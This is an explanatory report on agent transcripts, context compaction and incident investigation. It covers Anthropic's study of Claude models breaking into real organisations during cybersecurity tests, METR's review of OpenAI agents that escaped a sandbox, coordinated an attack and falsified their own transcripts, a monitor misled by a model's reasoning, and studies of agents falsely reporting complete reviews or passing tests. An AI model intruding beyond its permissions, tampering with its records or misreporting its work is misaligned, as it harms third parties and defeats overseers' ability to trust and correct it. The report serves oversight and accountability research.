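Logs collected outside the harness, for example by a service that passes requests to the model, can be harder to join. In the service that Zheng and Yang run, requests may arrive without a session identifier, and consecutive requests in one run can be hours or days apart, so their shared text may be the only way to connect them. Matching the text is also unreliable, because compaction and other edits change it. Zheng and Yang report such changes in 80% of sessions, but they also report that 3,794 of 5,951 sampled sessions (64%) never diverged from their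 earlier context. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but even the second implies that more than a third of sessions can't be joined simply by checking whether each request begins with the previous one.

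## Using the complete record to investigate incidents

A developer debugging an agent usually has its files and knows that something went wrong. Someone investigating an incident may have neither advantage, because the agent may belong to another company and may have done harm that nobody noticed. The people affected will also want an answer that doesn't rely on that company's word. Two investigations in 2026 tested how far stored transcripts can meet these needs. Anthropic investigated its own Claude models, and outside researchers conducted the other investigation at OpenAI.

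### What investigators need

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. They group the causes of agent incidents into system factors, such as training, the system prompt and the code around the model; contextual factors, such as an unclear task or a web page with malicious instructions; and cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misreading an instruction. The term "cognitive errors" refers to visible flaws in behaviour and does not imply that the model thinks as a person does.

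To tell these causes apart, they want a log of each component's inputs and outputs, including those of the filters that screen incoming text and the code that passes tool results to the model. If a coding agent fails to fix a bug, its replies alone can't show whether it overlooked an error message or never received it. They also want a record of each tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent used it.

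By this standard, compaction is also a component, with the history as its input and the summary as its output. In the hypothetical migration, an investigator who had the messages but not the summaries would record a cognitive error and recommend changes to the model. The second summary turned the instruction into permission to delete, so an investigator who had it would instead suspect the harness's handling of the history.

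Even when no log is misleading, investigators may have too little information to establish an incident's cause. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request, or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, they say, investigators would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

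They recommend that developers keep complete logs by default for a limited period, put redacted versions in incident reports and give investigators the full text on request. They accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible for customers with zero data retention.

### Finding incidents that nobody had reported

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. These tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve hidden text. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

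According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs, the earliest of them in April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything, so the intrusions might never have been discovered without the transcripts.

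However, Anthropic had relied on AI agents to do the search quickly, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Reading the original 141,006 transcripts more closely would not have uncovered it, because the missed runs were not among them.

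| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and downloaded user records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, then used a security company's leaked credentials | Simulated |
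| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organisation's machine after failing to abandon an impossible task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to cybersecurity and the logs of subagents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

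That is good evidence that the material searched contained few other incidents of this kind. But finding four known cases is a small test of the method, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. A scan for internet access could also miss harm that an agent did entirely inside a company's own network, such as deleting the old table in the migration.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first reading

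In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. It said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. The main evidence was the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, in which Claude often called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

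Anthropic changed its view after testing the stated belief in several ways. The Mythos 5 run concerned Anthropic most. That model reached the real internet at about action 30 of 1,881 and soon decided to upload the malicious package. At action 81, it noted that the package site's protection against bots looked real. It then wrote that uploading to the real site would be an attack and unacceptable, but concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

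The researchers first showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to other copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment about only three results, or about 1%. Part of this gap may be reasonable, because the model in the run had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access, and the copies didn't see the earlier context. But a model that kept seeing signs of a real system should have come to doubt the prompt.

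They then edited the evidence just before chosen points in the transcripts and reran the models from those points, much as a developer would when debugging. When the model took several more steps, another Claude model wrote the tool results. The table gives the share of reruns in which the model continued its course of action.

| Starting point | Edit | Carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the upload | None | About 45% |
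| | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7, with access to the real company | None | 69% |
| | A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal research model, at the point where it had stopped | None | About 95% |
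| | An invented company name in place of the real one | 100% |
| | Reasoning that opened by stating the target was real | 0% |

With signs of a real internet, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on at about the same rate. Its stated belief in a simulation therefore can't fully explain its actions. The explicit line removed the doubt and stopped the upload, although in 22% of those reruns Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

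Opus 4.7 had already described its target as real, so more evidence of that made no difference. It did respond to evidence that it had no permission, which suggests it had mistakenly assumed the company had agreed to take part.

The internal research model's result shows the risk of drawing conclusions from a single transcript. In July, Anthropic cited the model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. But when researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original outcome was probably lucky, though the model might have stopped later in some of the other reruns.

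The researchers also added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when three more turns followed it. An investigator who finds an instruction intact in the working context should therefore check how far back it was. In the migration, the user's instruction might have had little influence by step 140, even before compaction removed it. The test is only a rough guide to such cases, because Mythos 5 was already pursuing a harmful plan when it received the reminder.

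These methods have weaknesses. Edited transcripts and simulated tool results can't reproduce the original environment exactly. In many reruns, the model also started from a history that already contained its own misconduct, which may have made it more likely to continue. Language models graded most of the results, and Anthropic could not check all the grades by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. Still, all of these tests required the full transcripts.

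### Compaction in the Claude runs

Anthropic's report marks two compactions in the Mythos 5 run, at about actions 870 and 1,690, and others in the run by the internal research model. It also describes a change in Mythos 5's answers around its compactions.

The researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this peaked at about 88% soon after the model decided on the upload, then fell to about 15% by action 250. It dropped almost to zero after the first compaction and was still near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. After the second compaction, it jumped to about 40%.

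The jump is too large to dismiss easily, but Anthropic notes only that the answers changed abruptly after compactions. Its report does not describe the summaries or test whether they caused the change. A paired replay of the kind developers use in debugging could test this. The summary from action 870 matters most, because the model published the package between that compaction and the next. Anthropic has released the transcript of this run, so outside researchers can study it.

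### How much of the record OpenAI's investigators had

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the outside review of the Hugging Face attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents in its cybersecurity test from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The report does not mention compaction, so it gives no evidence about whether summaries played a part.

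The investigators' main sources were about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They used the board to check whether the transcripts were complete, because if an agent posted a message, its transcript should contain the action that posted it.

The check showed that the first set of transcripts was far from complete. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took a random sample of 100 messages, identified 15 about the attack and found the author of only three. OpenAI then did a larger test and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for the board's location. They already had some of these. In a new sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action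 behind 93 and the likely author of six more.

The larger set changed the findings. METR had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent. The investigators also learned that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. These falsifications were small and obvious, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones, so agents should not be able to alter the records of their own actions.

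Some evidence was still missing:

- METR estimates that the final set captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts ended early, and others had gaps because an agent's computing environment had reset to an earlier state. One agent noticed messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending.
- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see the time. In tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but a few estimates were wrong by hours.
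- On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system that agents had been using to communicate, which erased the earlier messages. The replacement was part of the response to a security problem, so the repair destroyed evidence.
- The investigators' copy of the board dated from 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR thinks later changes to the messages are unlikely but can't exclude them.

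Comparing two records would also work for smaller incidents. In the migration, an investigator could pick 100 changes from the old database's log and look for the matching commands in the session file. If only 30 had matches, either the session file would be missing a subagent's work or something other than the agent had been changing the database.

### Using AI agents to read the evidence

Many of the OpenAI transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. The investigators therefore gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI.

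For each kind of behaviour they wanted to find, the investigators had the model go through every transcript in sections, list relevant entries, rate the importance of each and explain the rating. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection, and wrote reports. The investigators read selected passages themselves, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than the investigators could check thoroughly.

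METR found several errors. One agent preparing a chart left out a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Results also depended heavily on how the investigators defined a behaviour. At least 20% of agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts under a strict definition, but about 50% did under looser ones.

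The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to check the account, it suggested that the account made the conduct sound too serious.

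GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign that it lied in its analysis but is not confident that it would have detected a lie. Using a model from another company would have reduced the risk of lying, though not the risk of ordinary mistakes.

An analysis agent's report resembles a compaction summary, since a model writes both from a history too long for the reader to check in full. The investigators could still return to the transcripts, however, and they found some of the errors that way. Such reports are therefore useful for finding passages to read, but they don't adequately replace reading them. METR says that its conclusions are less certain than they would be for a simpler incident, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

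### Records that nobody reads

Anthropic had the transcript of the January incident for about seven months before anyone identified the intrusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If the company had randomly selected 10% of the 141,006 runs, it would have had about a 53% chance of missing all six intrusions. Even a sample that included one would have helped only after the damage was done. The seven runs in the four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for someone to have intervened if a monitor had alerted them.

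Anthropic has since added a monitor that checks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Reading every transcript would not have been enough either, because the model's reasoning can mislead the monitor. Anthropic tested, on three of the incidents, a monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated led the monitor to classify the conduct as allowed. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

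Hiding the reasoning from monitors would have failed for the internal research model. The monitor flagged that run because the model had written about the harm. It flagged none of the tool calls or results, and Anthropic thinks it would probably have missed the incident without the model's comments. Checking each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, would probably have caught both cases, at roughly double the cost.

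Human readers can make the same mistake as the monitor. In its first account, Anthropic accepted much of what Claude had written about the simulation. An investigator could guard against this by using the agent's commands and their results to establish what it did before reading its explanations.

### Who controls the evidence

In both cases, the company whose models caused the harm also held the records and decided which transcripts to look for and who else could read them. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to share unfavourable findings, and that public databases of AI incidents depend mostly on news reports and voluntary submissions, which seldom include logs.

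OpenAI gave METR unusually good access, including raw reasoning and conversations with nine researchers, but it also limited the investigation. The period under investigation ended on 13 July, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the final report, and it limited direct quotes from the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts.

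METR took no payment and states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the removals noted in the report. It also admits that it made some drafting and editing decisions partly because it wanted to encourage companies to invite outside investigators, though it stands by its findings. The completeness check is the strongest reason to trust the report because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's assurances about the transcripts, but it does depend on a copy of the message board that OpenAI supplied.

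Anthropic has an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, with an initial term of eight weeks and an option to extend. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. METR can also see transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred. This matters because a company that shares only the transcripts of known incidents prevents investigators, perhaps unintentionally, from finding others.

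The organisations that Claude attacked have much less evidence. Their own logs may show which accounts and files an intruder used, but not why. In July, Anthropic said it could not yet release any transcripts except that of the Mythos 5 run, because it had to protect the affected organisations. That is a good reason not to publish them, but Anthropic could still give each organisation the parts that concern its own systems.

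## What users can inspect, and how it compares with what the agent did

Investigators at Anthropic and OpenAI could search thousands of transcripts, but the person who gave an agent its task usually has much less information. While the agent works, the screen shows a shortened list of its actions, sometimes with a few lines about its reasoning. When the agent finishes, it writes a closing message, the self-report, such as "All customer records migrated and verified, old table removed."

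The log of tool calls is better evidence than the agent's own account because the harness, not the agent, writes an entry for each call. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that one system may now act, explain the action and vouch for the result, and that a short closing message can hide when the decisive action occurred. By the end of the invented migration, compaction has also left the agent with only a summary of the deletion at step 430, and that summary may be wrong.

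### How much of the log reaches the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared closing messages with logs in SWE-chat, a public collection of people's work with coding agents that contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, mostly from Claude Code. A language model split each closing message into claims. Simple rules then matched claims to tool calls that named the same file or command, and a model decided the cases the rules couldn't settle.

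Omission is the share of tool calls that no claim refers to:

Om(L, R) = 1 − |{a ∈ L : some claim in R matches a}| / |L|

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, the reports omitted an average of 90.6% of the logged tool calls, mentioning about one in eleven.

This figure depends heavily on report length. The median session had 59 tool calls, and the median report made four claims, each of which could match only one call. Even an honest report of that length could cover at most 4 of the 59 calls, or 6.8%. If an agent truthfully wrote that it ran the tests after every change, it would get credit for only one test run.

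Users don't need most of the log either. *HANSEL* (Zhang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents and found that only about 3 of every 12 steps provided evidence for the answer. High omission means that a report includes little about how the agent worked, but it doesn't show that the agent was hiding anything. Reports omitted about as much whether or not the work went well, with omission only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

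Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the actions the report implied, using six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored the list against the log with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that are correct with the share of logged actions that the list includes. The average score was 0.202, so a reader could recover about a fifth of the log. This measure also depends on length, since a list of seven actions, all correct, would score only 0.21 against a log of 59. Even with a perfect score, the reader would not know which files the agent had changed.

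### Drift towards the plan

Agents often state a plan before they act. The study converted the plan P, the log L and the report R into sequences of action types and calculated two scores:

Div = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Rep = (LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)) / |R|

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the largest number of items that two lists share in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read, edit and test. It reads and edits but never tests, then reports doing all three. Div, the divergence from the plan, is 1/3. The report shares three items with the plan and two with the log, so Rep is also 1/3. A positive Rep means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

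In the 2,327 sessions with all three sequences, the median Rep was zero, and Rep was positive in 38.7% of sessions. It tended to be higher when the agent departed further from its plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back towards the plan when agents abandon it.

Part of that correlation follows from the formulas. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan must also appear in the log, so Rep can't be positive. The largest possible Rep grows with divergence. The correlation held after adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences, but that adjustment doesn't remove this effect. Repeating the calculation with random reports would show how much of the correlation comes from the formulas.

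### The check on false claims

The study also tried to measure how often reports contained false claims. The model that matched claims to the log judged 35.3% of them unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of its decisions by hand and agreed with only 56%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model accepted 67% of the claims in the sample, while the researchers accepted 36%. Because agreement was so low, they draw no conclusion about the rate of false claims.

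One report claimed that all tests passed, but the agent had only searched the test files and had not run any tests. Another claimed that the agent had pushed changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push command. These errors are dangerous because users rely on such claims. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). One shortcut they describe is treating test results as a guarantee that code is correct. That shortcut fails if the developer learns the results from the agent's message.

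### Claims to have read everything

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review a folder of files and report how thoroughly they had done so, a claim that software can check. The five tasks were planning a software team's next stretch of work, checking mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The files fitted within every model's context window, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room.

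Each of twelve models ran every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as read if the tool output of the main agent or a subagent included at least one line unique to that file. Even by this generous test, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). Another model then compared the agent's final reply and saved report with the list of unread files.

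| What the agent reported in the 774 incomplete reviews | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Disclosed the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues count the first two rows, 80.4% in all, as misleading. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim but usually didn't mention the gap, while Opus 5 always either disclosed the gap or falsely claimed a complete review.

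The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each folder. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

Requiring agents to delegate to subagents didn't solve the reporting problem. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, these agents were more likely to open every file. But when they missed some, they failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of their reports, depending on the model.

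These rates apply to demanding reviews and shouldn't be generalised to all work by agents. Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and spread the evidence across files partly because simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Anthropic has since released newer versions of the three Claude models. That agents left files unread is the most reliable finding because it comes directly from the tool output, whereas a model judged what each report claimed.

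### Inaccurate reports in real use

For evidence from real use, the same paper cites *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it did. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,600. That percentage is a share of visible disagreements, not of sessions, and the method misses any false report that the developer believed.

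The share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, even though the overall rate of such disagreements fell. The rise wasn't statistically significant within command-line tools or code editors alone. Some of it probably reflects a shift towards command-line agents, where inaccurate reporting made up 26.7% of episodes, compared with 20.4% in editors. This study also isn't fully independent of the one on omission, because about 5,800 of its sessions come from SWE-chat too.

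### The transcript file on claude.ai

On paid plans with code execution turned on, Anthropic's chat app, claude.ai, also summarises long conversations. The user can still scroll back through the conversation, so little on the screen shows that the model no longer has all of it. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* mentions only an occasional notice that Claude is "organizing its thoughts", and states that users' "full chat history is preserved so Claude can reference it".

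*The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) is a user's account of how this works and how it went wrong in one case. EshAlora had been playing out a thriller with Claude since August in a single chat of more than 6,000 messages, which the app had compacted at least six times. EshAlora's downloadable data included notes the model had received after four of those compactions. According to these notes, "the full uncompacted conversation is stored in a transcript file", which the model could open with its tools. EshAlora found no description of this file in Anthropic's documentation, and the help pages on context limits don't mention it or any way for the user to open it.

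After a compaction on 29 September, Claude couldn't remember recent scenes and filled one gap with a wrong guess. The transcript file no longer included anything from before that compaction. Claude then tried the app's tool for reading past chats, which, according to Claude, returned "Content redacted, chat flagged by safety classifier." A safety filter had stopped six replies in the chat between 21 and 24 September, but the app never told EshAlora that the whole chat was flagged. EshAlora retold the important events, and Claude wrote them down.

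This is one person's experience. The exported data show the notes and where the file began, but the redaction message comes only from what two Claude models told the user. EshAlora doesn't know whether the flag caused the file to lose its older text, because Anthropic had changed the app at about the same time. An unflagged chat in the same project kept its transcript back to the first message, but one comparison isn't enough to tell whether the flag or the app change was responsible.

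Some other products give users more information about compaction. Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction* describes a university chat service in which users can view and edit compaction, mark the compacted messages on screen, or turn the feature off.

Users may also not know what records a coding tool keeps. *Working With Claude Code Transcripts* describes a user who repeatedly asked Claude Code about saving a transcript, then learned from a web search that the program already stores every session on disk. *Transcripts no longer exported in full*, a post on the Cursor forum, reports that since about mid-January 2026 exported transcripts had left out the content of edits, the model's reasoning, and terminal input and output. Someone reading such an export might find "Changes applied" with no record of the changes.

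### Reasoning that users can't read

Even a user who finds the full log will rarely find the model's full reasoning in it. In SWE-chat, only 11.5% of sessions contained any reasoning text, and the typical entry was 40 characters, about seven words. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think these entries are summaries of the reasoning rather than the original text.

Asking about a model's reasoning can also fail. In EshAlora's chat, the filter first blocked a reply when the user asked why Claude kept showing its thinking and had stopped using some rules they had agreed on. The app labelled the block "reasoning_extraction", so the filter had apparently treated the question as an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning. The user was not trying to do that, and a reworded question that didn't mention thinking got through.

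Reasoning isn't reliable evidence of what an agent did, as Anthropic's investigators found with Claude's claims about simulations, but it can help explain an action. In the migration, the log would show the deletion, but perhaps only the reasoning would show that the agent had mistaken an earlier approval for permission to delete the table.

### Why reading the log helps less than expected

Full logs are tedious, and people don't read them well. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, studied a handful of software engineers using a coding agent and found that their engagement consistently declined as the task progressed.

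The best evidence on how people read these records comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. A list of actions can also be wrong if it contains descriptions of the actions rather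 than the commands and their results.

The second study tested three shorter displays of finished runs. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants made the correct judgement 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the design alone may not explain the gaps. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

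The last study compared the ordinary display with a new one that linked a checklist to log entries and screenshots. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary one, a difference of two answers out of 48. They also found errors somewhat faster with the new display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display.

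The checklist may have contributed to this misplaced confidence. The researchers prepared it from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly described as met received a green tick. The comparison may understate the value of a better display, because participants could use a browser and many did the task themselves.

### Aids that point to the evidence

The safest aids copy text without rewriting it. *chsum*, a program for Claude Code, copies lines from a session file and gives the line number of each. It lists the user's prompts in order, then the files changed and the commands run. A model writes only the optional timeline, which the program labels and prints below the text it came from.

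In the migration, this would put the user's sentence about the old table near the top. The deletion might be harder to find, because the default list hides commands that only look at files and shows just ten of the rest, with a count of the others. The digest also includes the agent's last reply, which is a self-report even when the program copies it exactly. Readers who want the full details can use the tool in Willison's *A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code*, which turns a session into web pages. Willison considers these pages clearer than Claude Code's own display. Both tools depend on the local session file, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default.

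Other tools link claims to evidence. *HANSEL* uses a model to identify the web pages behind an agent's answer and highlights the relevant passages. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds a graph that connects each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it, and demonstrates the method on coding and data-analysis examples.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a report that can mark a requirement as satisfied only if it includes a pointer to the log. For each requirement, the report records whether the agent behaved as if the requirement was satisfied, whether the agent's notes or tool inputs support that, and whether any tool output does. People and models both rated the resulting explanations as more faithful than those from a model simply asked to explain the log.

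However, the method has a weakness for accountability because it counts a requirement as consistent with the evidence even when the agent's own notes are the only support. It labels such requirements "self grounded". An agent that wrote "backup complete" without making a backup could pass, so users have reason to treat this label as a warning.

Claims about outcomes need a different kind of link. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface should link "all tests pass" to the action that verified it, and mark the claim if the log contains no such action. This would catch the report about tests that never ran. Counting the files opened would catch many of the false claims of a complete review, if the count covered the subagents' logs.

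Neither check would help with the migration, because "Old table removed" is true and a link would lead to a deletion command that worked. The user needs to know that the agent made this decision without the confirmation they had asked for. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can find such decisions. They took 100 SWE-chat sessions in which a user had objected to something, cut each one off before the objection, and asked a model to identify the decision that the user should have checked. In one of their examples, an agent's clean-up step could delete data that the user wanted to keep.

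The eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 when they read the original history. When Sun and colleagues grouped the history into requests, actions and responses, each with a reference to its source, seven of the eight models scored higher, but the best score was still only 0.52. Such a monitor could direct a user to the deletion, but would often miss it at this level of accuracy.

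## Keeping a complete record beside a compacted context: design, costs and objections

A link from an agent's claim to its log is useful only while the log still holds the original entry. A harness can shorten the working context repeatedly without losing any of the history if it stores the full history separately and builds the model's input from it. Programmers call this event sourcing. Bookkeepers have long worked in a similar way, recording each transaction in a ledger, correcting mistakes with new entries and calculating the balance from all the entries.

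### The log and the context built from it

The design has five steps.

1. A recorder gives every event a number, a time and a source, and appends it to a log. Events include the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results.
2. Nobody rewrites the log. If an entry is wrong, the recorder appends a correction and leaves the original in place.
3. Before each model call, the harness computes the working context from the log.
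4. When the context reaches its threshold, the model writes a summary. The recorder appends the summary as a new entry, with the numbers of the entries it replaces.
5. From then on, the harness puts the summary into the context where those entries used to be. The entries themselves stay in the log.

In the invented migration, the log would include these entries:

| Entry | Content | Points to |
|---|---|---|
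| Step 1 | User: "Do not delete the old table until I confirm" | |
| Summary 1 | "Keep the old table until the user confirms" | Steps 1–150 |
| Summary 2 | "Drop the old table once row counts match" | Summary 1, steps 151–300 |
| Step 430 | Command that deletes the table | |
| Summary 3 | "Migration finished, old table removed" | Summary 2, steps 301–450 |

An investigator can start from the deletion and follow the pointers from summary 2 to summary 1 and then to the user's own words.

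The harness should attach the pointers, because a model that writes a faulty summary could write faulty references too. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a coding agent whose software adds the identifiers after the model has finished, whatever the model wrote.

These pointers are coarse. Summary 2 points to 150 steps and 300,000 tokens but doesn't show which message each sentence came from. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, object to prose summaries partly because they take a tool output, the decision it informed and the action that followed, and turn them into a narrative with no sources. A pointer from each statement would fix this, though the harness would need a reliable way to match statements to entries.

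*L3M* (2026) follows the design strictly. Only one component may append to the log, and the same log always produces the same context. Resuming, rewinding or branching a session therefore uses the same calculation on a different portion of the log. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) also records the agent's rules and tools in the log, including any changes to them. This would close one of the gaps developers face when they try to rebuild a model's input from Claude Code's files. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) treats summaries as ordinary log events and reports that saving an event takes less than a millisecond.

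Products that follow this design can still mislead people who read their data. Cloudflare's *Conversation state and memory* describes a toolkit that stores each summary in a separate table, marked with the range of messages it covers, and never deletes the originals when it compacts. But the ordinary command for reading the history returns the summary in place of those messages, so a developer who uses it to export a conversation could mistake the compacted version for the complete one. The toolkit also shortens any tool output too large for a database row before saving it, so the log may hold only a preview. When a conversation needs another compaction, the model updates the existing summary. A harness should save each version of the summary, because overwriting the old one would lose the evidence of when an instruction changed.

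### What the agent gets back

Systems that keep the originals differ in whether the agent can read them again.

*StateComp* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to judge, at each point in a run, which past steps a summary could safely replace. The software then summarises only stretches of at least four steps and 1,000 tokens. It keeps the original history for auditing and never returns it to the agent. On 260 tasks in coding, office work, security and the web, the method cut total tokens by 52%, while the average score moved from 0.699 to 0.703. The score difference is too small to mean much, but the result shows that a harness can keep a record purely for people without making the agent worse at its job.

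Scroll, as described in *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026), is at the other extreme. The agent writes short programs that search the log and process what they find, and only the programs' printed output enters the context. With each response, the model writes a headline summarizing its progress, which the harness links to the entry's number. When older steps leave the context, their headlines stay as an index.

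Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression*, decide separately for each field in a tool result. Their software works backwards from what the agent still has to do, such as a planned operation or a final check, to the fields those steps need. One of their examples is an agent that looks for recipes and cookware and plays a cooking video. Each field gets one of four treatments:

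- exact, for oven temperatures and product names that the agent must report;
- summarised, for the advice in the video;
- replaced by a pointer, for web pages that the agent may need to reopen;
- dropped, for redundant search text.

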